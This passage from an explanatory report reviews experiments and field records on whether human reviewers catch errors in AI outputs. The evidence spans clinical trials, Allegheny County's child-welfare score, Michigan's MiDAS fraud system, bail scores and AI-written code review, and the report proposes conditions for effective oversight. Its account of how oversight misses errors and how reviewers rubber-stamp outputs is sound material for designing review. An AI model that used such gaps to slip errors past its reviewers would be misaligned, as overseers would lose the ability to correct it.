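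In the first block, the participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly, compared with 90% for the AI, so they must have rejected some of its correct recommendations. The AI was right about nine sounds and wrong about one, which means the participants rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of them caught the error.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the participants' accuracy equals their catch rate. They caught 58% of the errors, only 8 percentage points more than a person would have caught by ignoring the AI and tossing a coin, because there were only two possible answers.

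In the last block, participants who had first classified the sounds by themselves caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The size of that difference is very uncertain, with 24 people in each group and ten recordings, but the result does not support the idea that judging first protects people from bad advice.

The accuracy of participants' unassisted answers stayed roughly constant across the four blocks, so the participants hadn't become worse at hearing murmurs. But their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system.

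Few participants realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 mentioned a decline unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. An agency should therefore not rely on its officers to report that an update has broken the software, even if they correct some individual errors.

The design has weaknesses. The blocks always came in the same order, and in the last one the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings. The researchers intended the mismatch as an extra clue, but it means the effect of the AI's errors can't be separated from the effect of confusing evidence. The participants also could not examine a patient or consult a medical history. A real malfunction would probably be less extreme than the one in the experiment.

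### Wrong advice from a language model

Unlike a heart-sound classifier, which gives a one-word answer, a language model also gives reasons, and a fluent explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for a randomised trial of this risk in *Trust or Verify?* and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

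The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The graders who scored the answers did not know which group each doctor was in.

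| Measure | Unchanged advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group named the correct diagnosis in about 62% of the altered cases, or about 54% using the adjusted difference. Both figures are rough estimates of how often reviewers caught the wrong advice.

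The catch rate among doctors who read the bad advice was probably lower, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial also compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of the difference comes from the help that correct advice gave. The trial was small and used invented cases. Still, the size of the drop is hard to dismiss, because these doctors had recent training on this danger and were free to ignore the system.

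Advice from a language model can prevent many errors and still introduce new ones. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, doctors used written reports to classify deposits in the neck arteries, a task fairly close to a benefits officer's review of a medical file. With help from the model DeepSeek-R1, junior doctors made their most common mistake 21 times instead of 88. But 33 of their 800 readings went from right to wrong, mostly where the report was ambiguous or the case was near the boundary between two categories. A wrong recommendation would also look most reasonable for benefit claims near the eligibility threshold.

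### Errors that reviewers do catch

The type of error matters at least as much as the type of reviewer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers in the US check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. For each figure, participants saw a table from the report and the rules for a valid answer, and had to accept the figure or mark it as incorrect.

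Everyone checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, of which four had wrong suggestions. The catch rate depended heavily on what was wrong:

| Error in the suggested figure | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right digits from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for a valid answer | 31% |

Participants could find wrong digits by comparing two numbers on the same screen, but to find the broken rule they had to understand and apply it. Their accuracy there was 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because the figure appeared in the table and looked right. Participants also overrode correct suggestions because they lacked the relevant knowledge. Just 21% accepted a correct suggestion that made sense only to someone who knew two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity.

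A benefits officer would probably notice a wrong date of birth much more often than a misapplied rule about how long an illness must last. An agency that tested its officers only with typing errors could therefore record a high catch rate, but only for the least important mistakes.

Beck and colleagues also varied the working conditions. When participants had to type the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. They also made fewer wrong overrides, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. A small bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, nor did starting with three correct or three incorrect suggestions. Among participants who had answered an earlier survey, those with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

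The participants were not specialists, and the task had only ten screens, too few to cause much fatigue. The experiment also had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so it can't separate automation bias from the difficulty of the task.

Specialists who can see the original evidence can do well at catching AI errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 2.3%, which is close to the 3% in the benefits example. In 12 of those 120, the trial recorded harm from a pathologist adopting the AI's error.

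So the pathologists caught at most 90% of the AI's errors. The true rate could be much lower, because the 12 cases don't include errors that the pathologists would have made anyway. Even so, the result is much better than the mammogram figures. The most likely reasons are that the pathologists could see the tissue for themselves and that a working model made these errors naturally, whereas researchers who plant errors may choose more tempting ones. The trial is also some evidence that reviewers can catch errors even when they are rare.

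Wrong advice did modest harm in another study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*. People interpreting medical images became 13.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. For students, the loss was 9.6 points. On these figures, the AI would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. Because these thresholds are so low, a study can correctly report that AI helps reviewers even when its errors also mislead them.

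### When reviewers reject good advice

Reviewers can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring a system that is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI identified every severe case of a narrowed heart valve, while cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of these cases. With the AI's help, their reporting changed little, and the most experienced cardiologists were especially unlikely to change. The same independence would protect a patient from a bad system, so experience is valuable mainly when the expert's judgement is better than the AI's.

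Psychologists call this reluctance algorithm aversion. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission study of whether human overseers prevent discrimination. They recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a set of sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended partly on how well a chosen applicant had done.

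One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The last group received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so the warning made no apparent difference. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the AI consistently would have earned most of them more money.

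The recommendations still changed who was chosen. Without AI, professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women instead. The fair AI did not remove participants' nationality bias. The recommendations influenced each choice only weakly, but that was enough to change the overall result. Participants could not have noticed this change because they compared only two applicants at a time.

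In interviews, 13 participants tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. This suggests another reason not to expect much from individual overseers. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for this kind of task, though the stakes were a few euros and the jobs and loans were imaginary.

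### Averages across many experiments

The best-known meta-analysis of such results, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

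The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to 2023, so few involved modern language models. Later medical trials, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, fit the pattern fairly well. In one trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but the doctors and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone. Wang and colleagues also found in a review that doctors with language models did better on average than doctors without them, but there was a substantial risk that unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

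The comparison a study makes matters for a risk assessment. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their own participants failed the first standard when the AI was reliable and the second when it wasn't. Neither standard directly measures the share of AI errors that reviewers catch. Officers could lower the benefits system's overall accuracy with wrong overrides and still save many applicants from wrongful refusal, and an agency might reasonably accept that trade-off.

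### Comparing the results by task

Studies of automation bias often report small percentages that don't measure how often reviewers catch AI errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so this result does not mean that the experts resisted 93% of the AI's errors. Experts also switched from wrong to right 29 times, so the advice changed more answers for the worse than for the better. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

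The table gives catch rates where the experiments allow them, and the nearest equivalent elsewhere.

| Study | Reviewers and task | Share of outputs that were wrong | Result | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists rating mammograms | 30% after the first ten | 20% to 46%, rising with experience | Catch rate |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 physicians and final-year students classifying heart sounds | 100% in the last block | 58% | Catch rate, where guessing would give 50% |
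| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers checking emissions figures | 57% of those scored | 82%, about 77% or 31%, depending on the error | Share of errors noticed, where guessing would give 50% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors diagnosing written cases | 50% | About 54% to 62% | Catch rate estimated from group averages |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Pathologists examining lung tissue | 2.3% | At most 90% | Upper limit only |
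| Goulas and colleagues | 677 teachers correcting a harsh mark | 100%, one mark each | 47% of the error removed under an AI label, 54% under a colleague's | Average size of correction, not a catch rate |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 professionals choosing applicants | No output was individually right or wrong | Followed fair and discriminatory AI equally | No catch rate possible |

Ranking the mammogram and heart-sound catch rates against each other would be misleading. A radiologist had to choose the right category from several, while a heart sound was either normal or abnormal, so rejecting the AI's wrong answer automatically produced the right one. Many of the emissions participants had a similar advantage because they only had to say that a number was wrong, not supply the right one. The results for teachers and for hiring and lending can't be compared with the others on the same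 scale.

None of these numbers can substitute for the benefits agency's own catch rate. The closest match to a misapplied eligibility rule is probably the 31% for emissions figures that broke a rule, but it comes from online workers who had only a few screens of instruction. Trained officers should do better, but they would also see errors less often, in about one in every 33 files, compared with more than half of the online workers' screens.

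## What records from systems in use show

Records from systems in use are the best evidence of what human review achieves in everyday work. They come from reviewers with a backlog, habits formed over months, and real people waiting for the decision, whereas reviewers in an experiment judge invented or old cases for an hour or two. But the records don't list which outputs were wrong, and an error that nobody noticed is normally recorded as a correct decision.

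Later events fill this gap only partly. A court finds out whether a defendant it released comes back for trial, but never whether a detained defendant would have come back. A child-welfare office learns a lot about the families it investigates, but often nothing about the rest.

### The same override rate from different reviewers

An agency can easily count how often its officers reject the system's recommendation. This override rate adds together two very different numbers:

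overrides = errors caught + correct outputs overturned

Suppose three benefits agencies each receive 10,000 applications a month, and each records 200 overrides, or 2%:

| Agency | System's errors | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Errors that reach applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 180 | 20 | 120 |
| B | 300 | 30 | 170 | 270 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 110 | 10 |

Officers at agency B catch 10% of the system's errors and officers at agency C catch 90%, but managers at both agencies see officers overrule the system in 2% of cases. A drop to 1% could mean that the supplier improved the software or that officers stopped opening the files. Time stamps help a little, since an officer who signs a 40-page file after 20 seconds hasn't read it. But an officer who takes ten minutes may still have missed the error. The missed errors are all in files where the officer agreed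 with the system, so someone has to decide a sample of those files again to find them.

Approval logs from AI agents have the same weakness. If a user approves 98% of an agent's requests, the agent may rarely make mistakes, or the user may be clicking without reading. Interruptions are somewhat more informative because the user must have reacted to something, but people also interrupt when they change their minds. It's also unclear what users check before they approve. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues summarise, experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They may therefore approve actions because the plan looked sensible, without checking the actions themselves.

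### Staff who could look behind the score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how staff respond to wrong outputs from a system in use. In August 2016, the county began showing a risk score from 1 to 20 to the staff who answer its child-welfare hotline and decide which calls to investigate. The score reflected how likely a child was to be removed from home or become the subject of another call. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the system flagged the call for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

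The fault made some inputs read as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the score should have been and compared it with what staff did, using 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

| Calls after the launch | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls flagged as mandatory | 66% |
| Calls flagged as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
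| Displayed score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Staff dismissed 43% of the mistaken flags, somewhat more than the 34% of all flags they dismissed. They did much better when the displayed score was too low, and their suspicions were often justified. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case in more than half of those that should have scored higher, compared with 15% of the others.

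Staff who ignored the score and judged each call from what the caller said and what was in the records would have produced a similar pattern. There is some evidence that staff did use the score. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have deserved a mandatory flag, and afterwards 71%. But after the launch, the rate for these calls was about the same whatever score staff saw, so the displayed score can't easily explain the whole increase. The corrected score is also only what the software should have shown, not the true risk, and a worker with more information could have good reasons to depart from it.

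De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original records mattered. A family's history might be missing from the score, but staff could still find it in the county's database. Staff had also made these decisions for years without a score, and the researchers wonder whether people hired after the launch would do as well. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have discouraged staff from opening the records.

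A benefits officer is in a similar position to these staff if they can open the medical file, but not if they see only the system's summary.

### Fewer readers, more cancers found

The strongest field evidence for combining people and AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, AI software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

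The researchers could also count many of the errors that everyone had missed, because they followed the women for interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported these results in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the detection figures from an earlier analysis.

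| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the researchers had decided in advance to count any increase below 20% as no worse, and the whole range fell below that limit. They did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

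MASAI doesn't measure how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. No group had the AI decide alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added to the software. It shows that one complete arrangement of people and software worked at least as well as another.

That arrangement also gave less human attention to the examinations that the AI rated as lower risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the software version used in MASAI to past mammograms. The software gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so under MASAI's rule only one radiologist would have read the other 12.9%. It gave the top score to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the share for screen-detected cancers to 93.5% but left the share for interval cancers unchanged. An update can therefore make the software better at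 detecting cancers that radiologists already find without making it better at detecting those they miss.

A benefits agency could treat a successful appeal somewhat like an interval cancer, as an error that comes to light later. The comparison is imperfect because the cancer usually causes symptoms and is eventually diagnosed, while an error in a benefits decision may never be recorded if the applicant doesn't appeal.

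### Investigators who shared the computer's mistake

Michigan's unemployment agency provides an unusually direct comparison between decisions made by a computer alone and decisions involving staff. From around 2013, its MiDAS system searched claimants' records for discrepancies, decided whether they had committed fraud and started collecting the money, including from tax refunds and wages, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. MiDAS followed programmed rules and did not learn from data. For example, it treated a claimant's failure to return a questionnaire as fraud, according to the summary of an appeal court's ruling in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

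The state stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed:

| How the agency decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
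| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A higher rate, 93%, came from an earlier stage of the review. By then the state had re-examined 22,427 cases and reversed 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

A reversal meant that the fraud finding was wrong, but not necessarily that the agency owed the claimant anything. Most of these claimants had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The difference still mattered to them because fraud carried a penalty. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million in total.

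Cases that went to an investigator were about half as likely to be reversed as other cases, but investigators still let through about 9,900 unfounded findings. The review covered only cases that ended in a penalty, which leaves out those that investigators had cleared at the time, so the lower reversal rate doesn't show that investigators caught half of the computer's errors.

The published figures are consistent with investigators having caught 86% of the unfounded cases sent to them, or none. If 85% of those cases were unfounded, the same share as among the computer's own decisions, then 850 of every 1,000 were unfounded and 150 were sound. For 44% of the remaining findings to be unfounded, investigators must have cleared about 730 of the 850, or 86%. But if the computer sent them stronger cases, of which only 44% were unfounded to begin with, they could have caught none of the unfounded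 ones.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, attributes 72% of 6,872 reversals to the agency's practice of averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging turns this into $400 for every week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

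Even a careful investigator who averaged wages as the agency required would have confirmed the computer's mistake. Another 15% of the reversals depended on information that the agency obtained from claimants only during the later review. Longer or more careful reading would therefore have prevented few of these errors. In a benefits agency, if the system and the officers' manual both misstate how long an illness must last, an officer who checks the system's decision against the manual will not catch the error.

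### Which errors judges correct

Many US courts give judges a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, which the judge can override. Reformers hoped these scores would sharply reduce the number of people in jail, but in the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, the reduction was much smaller than hoped or absent. This was largely because some judges followed the scores much more often than others.

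Overrides also made outcomes less equal. In a 2019 working paper on bail decisions in Kentucky, Albright found that the racial gap in incarceration grew after the state introduced scores. Judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. A statewide override rate would not have shown either pattern.

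The direction of an error can also affect whether people follow a mistaken recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Maryland, where human error had made some recommended sentences too high or too low. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Benefits officers might do the reverse if their managers criticise them mainly for wrongful grants.

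These patterns aren't universal. After the launch in Allegheny County, staff investigated more of the calls that deserved a mandatory flag for both black and white children, and the increase was only slightly larger for white children. An agency therefore needs to measure its own override rates, separately for different groups of applicants and for grants and refusals.

### Twice the output, less human review

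Evidence on current AI comes mainly from software companies, where review leaves detailed records. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before somebody merges it into the product. If the change causes problems, a developer can revert it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, an active developer submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier 21.2. The company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

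The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Human review became less common and briefer:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
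| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people did more reviewing in total. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts also fell a little. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, but the results provide little evidence about how well reviewers catch errors. Reviewers who become more lenient will merge more changes, and developers revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault. The study did not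 measure defects, service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain.

Several explanations could account for the unchanged rates. The automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or the AI may have written better code than the developers had. Human reviewers may never have found many of the faults that lead to reverts. Or the code may still contain faults that no one has found. A benefits agency would face the same uncertainty if it halved its review time and the number of appeals stayed the same.

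A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and had nothing to add. Reviewers at the company did scrutinize AI-written code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

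Open-source projects show a similar mixture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI software. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The typical review rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors account for it.

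Code that gets reviewed may get more attention than before. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research on 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with code written by people. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people produced with AI closed without an explicit review, and that changes from developers with little stake in the code got less scrutiny than those from core members. An average over all pull requests therefore mixes carefully reviewed changes with changes that nobody reviewed.

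There are fewer records from banks, but some of their staff are worried about automation bias. In a survey of 230 US bank professionals described in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, 34% named it as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, more than chose any other answer. The survey did not measure how often reviewers missed errors. Records can also mislead. If an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person spends 11 hours checking them, a company may be tempted to report only the three minutes, according to Patrick Hall of George Washington University.

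### Reviewers who lose practice

A reviewer can also get worse at the underlying job. Mitchell and colleagues recount that in 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. As a machine does more of the work, its operators practise less, which leaves them less prepared for the moments when they most need to step in.

The best-known recent evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, when doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% after a period of routine AI use.

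The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some or all of the drop. The review treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. The drop also has to be weighed against the benefit of AI assistance, which raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial of 685 patients at other clinics. A doctor whose detection rate falls six percentage points without the software but rises fourteen with it still finds more growths overall, as long as the software works.

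For human review, however, unassisted skill is what matters. If the software overlooks a growth, the doctor has to find it alone. Similarly, a benefits officer who has spent two years agreeing with a system's recommendations may be slower to notice when it wrongly rejects a medical file that meets the rules. An officer hired after the launch may never have learned to decide a file without a recommendation. If the agency measures the catch rate in the first month, with staff who used to decide every case themselves, the result could overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch a few years later.

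### Where field and laboratory results agree

Both kinds of evidence suggest that reviewers do better when they can consult something other than the AI's output. Staff in Allegheny County could open the family's records, and the pathologists in the lung trial could examine the tissue. But this access isn't enough on its own, since the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could see the mammograms and most still followed the wrong suggestions.

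Errors in applying a rule are hard to catch in both settings. The online workers who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues missed most of the errors, and Michigan's investigators had an even harder task because their own rule was wrong. The Maryland judges resemble the Greek teachers, who corrected harsh marks more fully than lenient ones.

Dratsch's radiologists missed most of the AI's errors on mammograms, yet AI-supported reading in MASAI found more cancers than two radiologists did. The results are compatible because Dratsch measured performance when the AI was wrong, while MASAI measured it across all women, for most of whom the AI was probably right. The same can happen with benefits decisions. Suppose officers without any software would wrongly refuse 500 people a month. If a system makes 300 such errors and officers catch only 20% of them, 240 people are still wrongly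 refused. Wrongful refusals fall by about half, but 200 of the 260 avoided are due to the software and only 60 to the officers, so the improvement doesn't justify giving human review much credit.

### Why they may differ

Experiments are too short to reveal some problems. In a study by Schlicker and colleagues, doctors who classified heart sounds kept their unassisted accuracy over 40 recordings, but it could still decline over months. No experiment with a fixed number of cases can show what happens when a company triples the work and adds only 50% more reviewers. But reviewers at work can do things that participants usually can't, such as call a family back, ask a colleague or wait for another document.

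Real faults also differ from the errors planted in experiments. Planted errors often look plausible, while the Allegheny fault produced zeros that contradicted records staff could open. Other real faults are harder to notice than planted ones because they affect every case in the same way, as Michigan's averaging did.

The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because they leave out agencies that quietly corrected a fault or never found it. Outsiders learned about Michigan's errors after lawsuits and pressure from a member of Congress, and about Allegheny's because the county let researchers study the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that such faults are common but rarely discussed openly.

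Most of the field studies where the right answer is known also concern narrow systems that produce a score or a yes/no decision. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint on policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that such evidence does not carry over to general-purpose language models. A narrow system does one task with a fixed definition of success, so results from one place help predict results in another. But a language model writes free text, which can mislead by omission or emphasis even if every statement in it is true.

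The argument is only partly convincing for the benefits system. The system still recommends either granting or refusing benefits, and experienced staff can usually tell which is right. But the recommendation comes with a free-text summary, and an officer who relies on the summary could miss an error that a count of wrong recommendations would not show.

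## Designing a review step that can catch errors

The benefits agency decides what its officers see, how long they have, and what happens when they disagree with the system. It can also choose among several remedies for automation bias, though trials of some of the most popular have been disappointing.

### Five conditions an assessor can check

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to do something about it. Poorly designed oversight, they warn, can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. For an officer who approves each output, the requirements come down to five conditions:

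| Condition | Question for the assessor | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Can officers open the original records, and do the logs show that they do? | They work from the system's summary |
| Time | How long do experienced officers need for similar files without the system? | The schedule allows a fraction of that |
| Skill | Would this officer decide the file correctly with the system switched off? | Nobody has checked since the launch |
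| Authority | What happens to an officer who rejects more recommendations than colleagues do? | Rejections count against a target |
| Chance to act | Does anything happen to the applicant before the officer signs? | The system has already stopped a payment |

Evidence can look independent of the system even when the system selected it. If the system selects ten passages from a medical file, an officer who reads all ten in the original can still miss a letter that the system left out.

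Even a little extra work can also discourage reviewers from using their authority to disagree. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, online workers rejected fewer wrong figures when they had to type in a correction. An officer with full formal authority may still have to write a page of reasons to disagree with a result that they could accept with one click.

Reviewers seem less prone to automation bias when they have skill and a stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all used experts on tasks that resembled their own work, while five of the nine with it used paid online workers who had little knowledge of the task or reason to care about it. Benefits officers may therefore do better than many experiments suggest,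 though the mammogram results show that expertise alone doesn't prevent automation bias.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Time and outside evidence can even make review worse when the reviewer lacks the skill to judge the case. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated which answer was right, then revised their estimate after seeing an answer from GPT-4, which the researchers had told them was correct most of the time but not always. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, before giving a final estimate.

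GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants who saw its answers were right on 74%, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers, and this group scored 73%.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing against the answer and took this as support for it. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

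Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On its factual questions, participants were more often right when they had exchanged fewer messages with the model. This is consistent with participants answering on their own when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy can improve the overall score without participants catching any of the model's errors on the questions they find hard.

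The participants were not experts, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker where answers are easier to check. A benefits officer knows the eligibility rules but may know little about a rare illness. When a claim involves one, the officer should look for evidence that the refusal is wrong, or ask a medical adviser, because finding no obvious contradiction does very little to show that the refusal is right.

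### Judging the case before seeing the output

Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees. The usual remedy is to hide the system's answer until the reviewer has decided, but trials give this little support. In a study by Schlicker and colleagues, for example, judging first did not help doctors who were classifying heart sounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does cite research in which slow, deliberate thinking counteracted mental shortcuts like anchoring.

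In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians diagnosed cases with conventional resources only, with AI as a first opinion, or with AI as a second opinion after their own:

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI as a second opinion | 82% |
| AI as a first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The overall difference between the two AI arrangements could easily be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who started with the AI's opinion scored about 9 points higher. These scores don't measure how often clinicians caught the AI's errors. With an AI this good, any arrangement that made clinicians follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores.

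In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 clinicians in China assessed voice disorders, then saw the conclusion of an AI that had analysed the patient's voice. When the AI disagreed with them, clinicians switched to its answer in 39% of assessments where it was right and 30% where it was wrong. Their assessments improved on average, but there was no strong evidence that they could tell good advice from bad.

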